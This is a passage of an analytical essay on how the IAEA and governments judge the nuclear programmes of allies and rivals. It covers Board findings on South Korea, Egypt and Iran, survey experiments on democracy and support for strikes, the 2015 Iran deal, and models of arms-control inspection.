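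These differences justify treating Iran more severely, but they do less to justify not calling South Korea's breaches non-compliance. The closest match for South Korea's plutonium work is Romania's. In 1992 Romania's new government disclosed that scientists had separated about 100 mg of plutonium during Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship. The amount was tiny, the work was years old and the government cooperated, yet the Board called the work non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information". It did the same in March 2004 with Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons programme and was helping to dismantle it. The United States eased its sanctions on Libya the next month.

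The Board could therefore have found South Korea in non-compliance without punishing it. But Romania's new leaders could blame a fallen dictator, whereas South Korea's laser experiments had taken place under an elected government only four years earlier. Findlay also notes that the term "non-compliance" became politically charged only in 2003, during the dispute over Iran. By then a finding would have put South Korea in the same category as Iran and North Korea, which seems to explain the Board's restraint better than any technical difference from Romania.

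The IAEA was lenient with Egypt again after 2005. In 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Egypt's nuclear research centre at Inshas. Egypt said the particles had probably arrived on contaminated transport containers, but the IAEA had not identified the source when it published its report for 2008. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Goldschmidt complained that the secretariat had not told the Board promptly about the 2007 discovery. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, was Egyptian, and he said he had told his staff to apply the same standards to Egypt as to any other country.

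### Iran's first finding

The agency was also lenient with Iran at first. In November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had breached its obligation to comply with its safeguards agreement. The Board made no finding of non-compliance, mainly because Iran had promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. In August 2005 Iran resumed converting uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, and on 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance.

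According to the IAEA's statement for 2005, the finding rested on breaches set out in the November 2003 report. The Board had known about them for nearly two years, so Iran's renewed activity explains the timing better than any new evidence about its past. The Board was using a finding about past breaches to respond to Iran's current behaviour. Doing so gives states a reason to cooperate, but it also means two governments can commit similar breaches and receive different verdicts.

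In January 2006 Iran restarted centrifuge work at Natanz, and in February the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China, Brazil and Egypt voted in favour.

### How the secretariat tailors inspections

The Board has ruled on only a handful of states, but the secretariat must decide how to inspect every state with a safeguards agreement. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on each declared plant separately. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, they also began to assess what a country's whole nuclear industry would allow it to do. Since 2004 the IAEA has called this approach the state-level concept.

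For a state such as Brazil or Iran, IAEA analysts first map the technically possible routes to weapons material, including those that use undeclared plants. They decide what inspectors would need to detect on each route, choose suitable checks and turn these into an annual plan. Two states with the same type of safeguards agreement can therefore receive different inspections. By the end of 2019, the IAEA had written such plans for 131 states.

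The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) limits the differences between states that analysts may consider to six factors:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and what the IAEA has been able to conclude about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities;
- the quality of its national system for tracking nuclear material;
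- whether the IAEA can use particular methods there, such as remote monitoring or unannounced inspections;
- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate;
- the IAEA's past experience of inspecting the state.

The list does not include alliances or forms of government, and the document expressly excludes political considerations. It also ties cooperation to facts inspectors can check, such as whether a state files its reports on time, grants visas and lets inspectors take samples. South Korea would have scored badly by these standards in early 2004 and well a year later.

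Some governments doubted that the secretariat would apply the concept so neutrally. Mayhew (2021) recounts in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* that in 2012 Russia accused the secretariat of a "selective approach" to the member states' resolutions and of deciding on inspections "behind closed doors". Opponents in general feared that politics would begin to affect the IAEA's conclusions. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in non-compliance, largely on the basis of American intelligence. Mayhew thinks the secretariat had explained its methods poorly rather than hidden them. After a year of consultations, even some of the more outspoken critics received the 2014 document well.

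Intelligence from other governments is still the most plausible way for bias to enter the IAEA's judgments. The IAEA says that it corroborates this material, and that most of the information it uses comes from the inspected state or its own inspectors. But American and Israeli agencies have much more reason to search for secret sites in Iran than in South Korea. Even if the IAEA checked every tip with equal care, it would still receive more tips about Washington's adversaries than about its allies. The IAEA's own methods partly correct for this, since it found South Korea's plutonium particles by sampling and Egypt's experiments by reading scientific papers.

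### The finding of 2025 and the referral of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because Iran had not explained the uranium particles at undeclared sites. According to Newsday (2026), Iran had failed since 2019 to give technically credible answers about where the material came from and where it was.

South Korea had taken about as long to explain its plutonium particles, a little over six years from their discovery. But the IAEA waited two years before questioning South Korea, because its sampling technique was new and it was cautious about the first results. South Korea also eventually admitted the experiment and gave inspectors equipment and material to examine, while Iran offered explanations that the IAEA did not find credible. The Board therefore had better grounds for a finding against Iran, though the comparison also suggests that South Korea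 cooperated less promptly than its defenders say.

The Board again delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists meetings in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 at which the Board gave Iran more time. The four governments said that Iran had since refused inspectors access to every nuclear facility, and that the statute obliged the Board to report its non-compliance. Their resolution to report Iran passed on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions and one country barred from voting over unpaid dues. China, Russia and Niger opposed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*.

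The resolution also called on Iran to enter talks "seriously and without preconditions" (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). It imposed no sanctions, and Russia and China can veto any new ones in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility".

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the IAEA board had no basis for reporting Iran to the Security Council because Iran "has not been in non-compliance". In bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), he attributes the alleged violations to the American and Israeli attacks. Gulf News reports that Iran's mission in Vienna had already accused the IAEA of "politically influenced reporting".

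Baghaei's argument is somewhat persuasive against the complaint about access, but it does not rebut the June 2025 finding, which came a day before the first attack and concerned particles that inspectors had collected years earlier.

### Alignment or evidence?

| Date | Decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **September 2005** | Non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
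| **February 2006** | Report to Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
| **June 2025** | Non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
| **June 2026** | Demand for access and information | 21 | 3 | 10 | Russia, China, Niger |
| **September 2026** | Report to Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia, China, Niger |

Russia's and China's votes are hard to explain by evidence alone. Both voted to report Iran in 2006, when it had no working enrichment plant. By June 2025 Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, yet both opposed even a finding of non-compliance. They could argue that the finding concerned old particles rather than the stock, which inspectors were still monitoring. But their relations with the West had also changed. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Iran had supplied Russia with drones for the war.

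Western governments' votes also match their alignments. The thirteen countries that joined the four sponsors in proposing the 2026 referral, among them Japan, Australia and Argentina, are all American allies or partners. Because the evidence against Iran was strong, we cannot tell from their votes alone whether they would judge an ally by the same standard. The American position on South Korea in 2004 is more revealing, because the United States had argued that the Board should report Iran automatically and then opposed reporting an ally.

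The Board's wider record is hard to interpret for a similar reason. There are few cases, and friendship with Washington so often coincided with minor breaches that we cannot tell from the findings how much each contributed. Besides Iran, Libya and Romania, the Board has found Iraq, North Korea and Syria in non-compliance. All but Romania were adversaries of the United States, but those five had also worked on weapons or, in Syria's case, very probably built a secret reactor. The Board made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt, which were friendly to Washington and whose undeclared experiments were small.

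The votes of governments less committed to either side are a better test. The Board's membership did not change between the June and September 2026 votes, but two more governments supported the September resolution and two fewer abstained. Iran refused inspectors all access during those three months. Western lobbying might also have won the extra votes, but the September resolution was harsher, so governments that only wanted to stay out of the dispute had more reason to abstain than before.

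## When capacity is held equal, do alliance and regime type change the judgment?

The IAEA's votes reflect both a country's friendships and its conduct, but survey researchers can separate the two by asking about an invented country. They describe its nuclear programme to every respondent in the same words, vary one other detail at random, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups of respondents alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers should come from the detail that varied.

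### A country six months from a bomb

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran an experiment of this kind in American and British opinion polls to learn why democracies almost never fight one another. Respondents read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months. Its motives were unclear, and it had refused all requests to stop. Tomz and Weeks randomly varied the country's regime type, alliance status and trade, so the democracies were no more likely than the autocracies to be allies. They then asked whether respondents would support a military strike on the country's nuclear sites.

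Among Americans, support for a strike was 11.4 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.9 to 17 points. British respondents were also substantially less willing to attack a democracy. People in both countries saw the democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it was more immoral. Their reluctance was not explained by an expectation that the attack would cost more or fail.

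The probability of weapons intent, p, barely affects these answers, because respondents already know that the country is building a bomb. Under the rule that a government should act when p × H exceeds C, describing the country as a democracy can only lower H, the harm expected from the bomb, or raise C, which here includes moral objections to attacking. The experiment is therefore good evidence for Wendt's point that people fear a friend's weapons less than an enemy's. It doesn't show whether people would be slower to suspect a democracy that had built an oversized enrichment plant, a question closer to the one about Japan or Brazil.

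The effect is large for one line of text, but small compared with the difference in American policy. The United States gave Japan thirty years of advance consent and sent bombers to Iran. If officials respond to regime type about as much as the public does, regime type alone cannot explain that difference.

### What people read into the word "democracy"

A respondent who reads that a country is a democracy may assume other things about it. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey repeated the experiment and asked people to guess what the country had been like ten years earlier. Those who had read about a democracy were more likely to guess that it had been rich, Christian, mostly white, a major trading partner and an American military ally.

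In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) argued that the assumption about race explains much of democracy's effect on support for a strike. They told all their respondents that the country was not an American ally, traded little with the United States, was mostly Christian and had forces half as strong as America's in the region. In their first survey, of 1,626 American adults, a third of respondents learned nothing about race, and the rest read that the population was mostly white or mostly non-white. The second survey, of 2,659 adults, left out the white version to estimate the other two more precisely. Respondents rated their support for a strike from one to five, so an effect of −0.31 means that support was about a third of a step lower for a democracy.

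| Survey | What respondents read about race | Effect of democracy on support for a strike | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | Nothing | −0.31 | −0.59 to −0.03 |
| **First** | Mostly white | −0.31 | −0.61 to −0.02 |
| **First** | Mostly non-white | −0.19 | −0.48 to 0.09 |
| **Second** | Nothing | −0.56 | −0.75 to −0.37 |
| **Second** | Mostly non-white | −0.31 | −0.50 to −0.12 |

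Americans still favoured democracies when they knew the country was not an ally, so an assumed alliance cannot be the whole explanation.

In the second survey, the advantage of being a democracy was 45.1% smaller for a non-white country. Rathbun and colleagues found the strongest pattern among ethnocentric respondents, people who agreed, for example, that most other cultures are backward compared with their own. In the first survey, more ethnocentric people gave democracies an advantage of 0.52 when race was not mentioned, but this advantage disappeared when the country was non-white. Less ethnocentric people hardly distinguished between democracies and other states. The researchers found a similar pattern in the American data from 2013, using hostility to immigration as a stand-in for ethnocentrism.

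*Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks 2025) reanalyses the same surveys in reply. If race explains democracy's effect, people should be more willing to attack a non-white country than a white one. Rathbun and colleagues had registered that prediction before collecting their data, but the first survey showed no significant difference (p = 0.15). Tomz and Weeks then combined the white and non-white versions. Democracy lowered support by 0.25 when respondents knew the country's race and by 0.31 when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance.

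They also found a flaw in how Rathbun and colleagues read the white version. Rathbun and colleagues expected it to leave the effect unchanged because people already assume that a democracy is white. But respondents who read about a white dictatorship would have had to drop the assumption that a dictatorship is not white. With both kinds of country white, race could no longer distinguish them, so under the racial theory the effect should have shrunk, but it stayed at 0.31.

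The reply also drew on the 2018 experiment, in which people had described the invented country in their own words. Two coders read hundreds of these answers without knowing which version each person had seen, and found no mention of skin colour. When the survey asked directly about race, 16% of people thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, against 6% for other states. The difference is real, but even for democracies most people did not make this assumption. Tomz and Weeks accept that open answers could miss associations that people are unaware of or prefer not to write down.

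The evidence favors Tomz and Weeks on whether race "erases" the effect of democracy. In both surveys, a statistically significant effect remained after respondents learned the country's race. It is still unclear how much race contributes. The first survey's margin of error is so wide that stating race might have removed none of the effect or all of it. In the second survey, the reduction for non-white countries just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show that race has no influence.

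Even a strong racial effect would do little to explain how Washington sorted the four countries, because most Americans would probably call both Japan and Iran non-white. Religion separates the two countries better. Rathbun and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people were more willing to use force against an Islamic country than a Christian one, but Japan is not a Christian country either.

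### Alliance, shared identity and power

Two survey experiments on human rights come close to testing whether people hold allies and rivals to the same standard. The researchers varied whether a country abused human rights and whether it was an American ally. Respondents were more willing to support military action against an abuser and showed no sign of excusing abuses by allies.

That result is reassuring, but the survey presented the abuses as facts, whereas the purpose of a nuclear surplus is ambiguous. People who would condemn an ally for a proven abuse might still decide that its spare plutonium was meant for peaceful use.

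*Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero 2007) reports three laboratory experiments in Spain and the United States that measured how threatened people felt. This is closer to a judgment about another state than support for bombing it is. People felt more threatened when their own side was militarily weaker, and less threatened when they shared an identity with the other side. In two of the three experiments, the effects of power and identity also depended on each other. The results give some support to both Walt's emphasis on power and Wendt's emphasis on relationships, but neither factor explains them alone.

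However, shared identity is a poor substitute for alliance. States can ally against a common enemy while disliking each other's politics, as Britain and the Soviet Union did against Germany. South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, which presumably strengthened its claim to a shared identity with the United States, but the US government kept refusing to let it enrich uranium for more than three decades.

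The finding about power may not hold generally either. In surveys of Russian elites, those who felt Russia's power was rising were more likely to see the United States, Ukraine and NATO as threats, and an experiment in the United States also found that rising power made people feel more threatened. Perhaps a growing power acquires more interests to worry about, while a state that is weak against a particular opponent has simpler reasons to be afraid. Strong states may not always judge a rival's surplus more calmly than weak ones do.

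### The same question in Brazil and China

Americans and Britons have unusual experience of using force abroad, so researchers put a similar question to 4,214 people in Brazil and 5,744 in China in 2013, and another 2,500 in China in 2015. In the scenario, "Country A" could attack the nuclear sites of "Country B". Leaving the countries unnamed kept respondents from thinking about their own neighbours and avoided asking directly about Chinese security policy, which Chinese rules forbid researchers to do. The researchers varied whether Country B was a democracy and whether the United Nations had authorised force. The table gives the approximate share of people who supported an attack.

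| | UN authorised force: democracy | UN authorised force: not a democracy | No UN authorisation: democracy | No UN authorisation: not a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brazil, 2013** | 38% | 47% | 26% | 31% |
| **China, 2013** | 54% | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| **China, 2015** | 58% | 58% | 44% | 49% |

Overall, Brazilians were 7.7 points less willing to support an attack on a democracy than on a non-democracy. In both Chinese samples the difference was only about 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. But *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* also used a large survey experiment and found that the Chinese public shared the reluctance seen in democracies. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the margin of error in the 2015 sample allows for an effect of up to about seven points. Asking about two unnamed countries may also have weakened people's reactions.

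If Chinese citizens do prefer to spare democracies, loyalty among democracies cannot be the only reason, since China isn't one. They may think democracies are less dangerous. An American who expects less harm from a democracy's bomb might then hold a belief that people outside democracies share, although that belief could still be wrong.

UN authorisation mattered more than regime type in both countries. It raised support for an attack by 12 to 17 points in Brazil and by roughly 8 to 14 in China. This suggests that people will take guidance from a body outside the dispute, but it is weak evidence about how they would treat an IAEA finding. Unlike an inspectors' report, the UN authorisation in the experiment also made an attack lawful and implied that other governments would go along with it.

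### Which programmes governments attacked

Governments, unlike survey respondents, have to live with the results of a strike. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attackers have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. For example, Iran and Iraq each bombed the other's reactors during their war in the 1980s.

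Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including plans that governments dropped gave them more cases and kept them from treating a government that nearly attacked as if it had never been worried. In their statistical tests, a state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when their foreign policy interests diverged.

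The main estimate for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This is a coefficient on the statistical model's scale, not a probability, but it is nearly three standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. According to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, another team reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figures. That confirms the calculation, but not the historical judgments behind the data, such as what counts as "seriously" considering a strike. Governments that open their archives will also seem to have considered more attacks than those that don't.

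These findings agree with the surveys on regime type and add past conduct, which the surveys leave out. They do not separate suspicion from fear of the consequences, because two states that have fought each have more reason to want a bomb and would each suffer more if the other got one. Past conflict should therefore raise both p and H. The programmes also differed in size, secrecy and purpose, and a statistical model can adjust for these differences only to the extent that somebody has measured them.

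In an earlier version of the work, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. The decision to attack depended instead on whether they expected the other state to use its weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Israel's decision to bomb Iran in 2025 only partly fits this finding. All three features in the model were present, but Israel attacked only after Iran had lost much of its ability to retaliate. An average over sixty years can hide that kind of timing, because a government may accept the risk of retaliation in principle and still wait until the risk falls.

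### From the public to officials

Most survey respondents have never read an inspection report and answer in minutes, but their views can still affect policy through politicians. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) gave members of Israel's parliament a hypothetical crisis and varied what they read about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it. If voters are less alarmed by a democracy's bomb, their representatives have a reason to act less alarmed too, regardless of their own views.

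There is less evidence that officials share the public's assumptions. Rathbun and colleagues measured how similar the contexts of different words were in British parliamentary speeches from 1945 to 2000. They reported that the speeches linked democracy with whiteness, as a large collection of ordinary English texts did. But the method's results depend on the words chosen. They represented race with words such as "western" and "non-western". When Tomz and Weeks used the US government's racial categories instead in the ordinary texts, the words for democracy were closer to terms for Black and Hispanic people than to terms for white people. The result for Parliament is therefore poor evidence of how ministers think.

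The nuclear experiments all settle whether the country wants a bomb, so they can't show whether people interpret the same surplus differently in an ally and a rival. A better test would describe a country whose enrichment plant was larger than its reactors needed. Half the participants would read that the country was an ally and half that it was a rival, and all would estimate the chance that it was seeking nuclear weapons. They would then learn that it had refused inspectors access to another site, and estimate again.

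The first answers would show how far apart the participants' starting estimates were, and the second would show how much weight they gave to the refusal. Participants who raised their odds sharply for the rival but hardly at all for the ally would be using two standards, unless they could explain why a peaceful ally would refuse more often than a peaceful rival. Intelligence analysts and former inspectors would be the best people to ask, since governments rely on judgments like theirs.

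## Can openness make up for a lack of trust?

People in a survey experiment know only what the researcher tells them, but a real government can decide how much of its nuclear programme outsiders see. A government that its rivals distrust might hope to win acceptance by showing more. The nuclear cases include one example of each combination of trust and openness, as judged from Washington.

| | More open to inspectors | Less open to inspectors |
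|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | Japan: keeps its plutonium with American consent | Brazil: keeps its centrifuges without the Additional Protocol |
| **Distrusted** | Iran under the 2015 deal: kept a small enrichment programme until the United States left the deal | Iran since 2021: lost its known plants to bombing in 2025 |

Japan has both trust and openness, so we cannot tell from its case which matters more. Brazil's case suggests that trust can make up for some missing openness. Iran has had neither since 2021, but it also built up its stock of uranium enriched to 60% in those years, so reduced inspection was not the only thing that alarmed its enemies. South Korea fits the table badly because it has accepted the Additional Protocol since 2004, yet for another two decades Washington still refused to let it enrich uranium, more from worry about precedent than from suspicion.

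Iran under the 2015 deal is the only case left that can test whether openness makes up for a lack of trust. The best comparison is with Iran after 2021, because it had the same enemies and, until February 2026, the same supreme leader.

### The 2015 deal

Iran reached the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015. It took effect in January 2016 and limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

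| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Length of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Centrifuges** | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 first-generation machines enriching at Natanz | 10 years |
| **Purity** | Up to 20% until early 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| **Stock** | About 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas, or about 200 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| **Fordow** | Enrichment | No enrichment | 15 years |

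Negotiators aimed to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, to at least a year, up from two or three months. That figure follows from the limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock. A first-generation centrifuge does roughly 0.9 units of separative work a year, so 5,060 of them do about 4,550. Making one weapon's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, or fourteen months with those centrifuges. Using the permitted stock of enriched uranium would have cut that to about a year. With the 60% enriched uranium Iran held in June 2025, the same centrifuges could have made a weapon's worth in about ten days, though Iran would still have had to build the weapon.

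The deal also let inspectors monitor things that ordinary safeguards do not cover. They could track newly mined uranium for 25 years and centrifuge rotor production for 20, which would make it harder to supply a secret plant. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally. If it refused access to a suspect site, a commission of the parties could order it to open the site, and Iran, Russia and China together lacked the votes to block the order. The process could take up to 24 days, which is too short to remove every trace of uranium from an enrichment hall but might be long enough to hide computer modelling or a small explosives test.

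From 2016 until mid-2019, the IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its enrichment limits. Iran twice went slightly over its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, and shipped the excess abroad. But the agency never reached the broader conclusion for Iran that it reaches for Japan, because it was still assessing whether Iran had undeclared material.

President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that its limits would expire, that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also cited documents Israel had just published about Iran's past weapons work. He did not rely on any IAEA finding that Iran had exceeded the deal's limits.

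Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments looked for ways around the sanctions. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on the amount and purity of its enriched uranium. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and dropped the limit on centrifuges in January 2020, but it kept applying the Additional Protocol until February 2021. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted.

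### Warning time and intent

When President Obama announced the Iran nuclear deal, he said it was built on verification, not trust. Trump said in 2018 that the deal had "a giant fiction" at its heart, the idea that Iran wanted only peaceful nuclear energy. They disagreed about whether the deal depended on Iran having peaceful intentions.

In the short term, Obama had the better argument. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Iran wants a bomb, that an Iranian bomb would do 1,000 units of harm, and that an attack would do 100. If two months' warning gives a 50% chance of stopping Iran in time, the expected harm from waiting is 150 units and the observer should attack. If a year's warning raises that chance to 90%, the expected harm falls to 30 and the observer should wait, despite trusting Iran no more than before. Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, held a similar view.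 Less than two weeks before Trump withdrew from the deal, Mattis told senators that it read almost as if its drafters assumed Iran would try to cheat, and he called its verification fairly robust.

Trump's complaint about expiry is harder to answer. Once the limits on centrifuges and uranium stockpiles lapsed, the warning time would shrink again, and an observer who still saw a 30% chance of weapons intent would have as much reason to worry as before the deal. A temporary deal therefore has to be renewed unless the observer comes to trust the other government before it expires.

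In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and it then filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. A government rushing to build a bomb would hardly have taken either step, so Iran's compliance gave observers some reassurance. But a government willing to wait might have taken both, since it could make more uranium later, as Iran did.

Inspections also gave observers a more accurate view of Iran, and less reason to trust it. In 2019, inspectors used their access under the Additional Protocol to take samples at Turquzabad, where Iran had kept undeclared material or equipment during the first two years of the deal.

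The inspections seem to have changed few American opponents' minds about Iran's intentions. No Republican senator supported the deal in 2015, before inspections under it had begun, and the IAEA's favourable reports did not win the party over. The monitoring did much more to lengthen the warning time than to persuade opponents.

### Why a state might fear inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that good enough monitoring can remove the need for trust. Two rivals would both save money by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom agree. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. But a state can make cheating visible by letting in enough inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often keep inspectors out.

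In their model, one state could arm in secret while a rival monitors it. In each round the first state can spend k on arming, with a chance λ of success. If the attempt fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. A deal creates a surplus S, the value both sides save by not arming or fighting, and the rival can use it to reward compliance. G is what the first state would gain from being newly armed rather than punished. Leaving out the model's small discount for later payoffs, the first state will comply if

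[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward that a state risks by cheating. The state loses it if the rival detects the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because success makes the new weapons obvious. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and the chance of success is 10%. The rival must then detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If better engineering in the first state raises the chance of success to 15%, the rival must detect at least 76%. A technically advanced state therefore needs closer monitoring, even if its government is sincere.

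Closer monitoring also reveals more about a state's defences, and at some point the rival may learn enough to prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Suppose this happens once monitoring is good enough to detect 70% of failed attempts. The less advanced state can then accept any level between 44% and 70%. No level works for the more advanced state, because the 76% needed to reassure its rival would leave it open to attack. So although inspection can replace the rival's trust, the inspected state still has to trust the rival not to misuse what it learns.

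Iraq before the 2003 war is the clearest example. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had penetrated earlier UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security and had concealed his weapons programmes. In recordings of his meetings, officials worried that further inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Obstruction is weaker evidence of weapons intent when a government behind the inspections is trying to overthrow the leader.

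Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This is less convincing, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and even proof that he had disarmed might not have satisfied Washington.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not safely accept such inspections itself. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

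Coe and Vaynman think the same trade-off explains why the 2015 deal monitored Iran's civilian plants closely but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They overstate the contrast a little, because inspectors could request access to military sites. But their theory does answer Trump's complaint. Unrestricted access to the bases might have revealed valuable targets to the United States, so Iran could have refused it even if it had no weapons work to hide.

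### Which technologies states can inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, since inspectors must look more closely when the two are hard to distinguish. They also consider how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes more unrelated secrets. They apply both criteria to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

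| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships: agreements that relied on spying or restricted inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, satellites: almost no agreements |

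Long-range rockets show that the military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted inspectors to check which rockets were missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open pads. American intelligence could tell them apart from a distance, and the two governments agreed to limits without inspections.

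Enrichment and reprocessing plants remain hard to classify from outside, but there are few of them and they usually stand apart from other military work. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they did not mention a wider military risk. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany had no secret bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

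The pattern is plausible, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the technologies and the outcomes, and only two cases fall in the most favourable category. They also expect that states will hardly be able to control AI by agreement, but this forecast is about AI systems and their code. Their study covers whole weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and leaves out components such as microprocessors.

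### Did inspection data help Iran's attackers?

Vaynman and Volpe accept that inspection data could help an enemy target nuclear sites, but they consider the risk modest because the data would reveal little about other forces. That was reasonable for West Germany, but Iran's enemies wanted to destroy the nuclear sites themselves.

Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, says that sharing information with the IAEA put Iran in danger. According to Iran International, he said in November 2025 that the first site struck that June was a plant making fuel plates for the Tehran research reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about its location. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) reports that a year later he accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, of passing information to Iran's enemies. Iran has also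 written to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to prevent misuse of inspection data (Associated Press).

Grossi's best-known reply addresses Iran's charge that he gave Israel an excuse to attack, not the charge that data was leaked. He said that his warnings "could never be conceived as a justification" for war, according to Stickings (2025). The IAEA also quoted him as saying that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. In October 2026 he told the UN Security Council that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). None of these statements shows whether anyone leaked data. The agency's agreements require it to protect confidential information, but that requirement cannot rule out a leak.

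Eslami's specific claim is weak. IAEA reports had mentioned a fuel-plate plant at Isfahan for years, so its existence was public, though its exact building may have been secret. Natanz and Fordow were already well known. Israel had also stolen Iran's archive and killed Iranian scientists, so it had good sources outside the agency. Washington would also have less reason to offer the $20 million reward if Grossi were already telling it everything.

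Iran has a stronger argument that does not depend on a leak. In Coe and Vaynman's ideal arrangement, an outside monitor reveals only whether a state is complying. The IAEA gives its member governments, including the United States and Israel, much more information. Its ordinary reports included how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how much uranium it held at each enrichment level, which could have helped both countries decide what was worth bombing and judge what might have survived.

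Still, nobody bombed Iran's nuclear sites while inspectors had their fullest access. The attack came more than four years after Iran had reduced that access, when its uranium stock was far more dangerous. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which openness makes an attack easier but a working deal gives the other side a reason not to launch one. However, this is only one case, and the collapse of Iran's air defences also affected the timing.

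Since the bombing, Iran has refused to let inspectors into the damaged sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Rules on who sees the data, and when, could in principle reduce the danger to Iran. But later openness cannot fully undo the effects of delay. Murphy reports that the four Western powers told the IAEA's board in November that inspectors had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. If Iran reopened the sites, inspectors could weigh the uranium they found, but they would struggle to establish that none had been moved elsewhere.

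### Does openness need good relations first?

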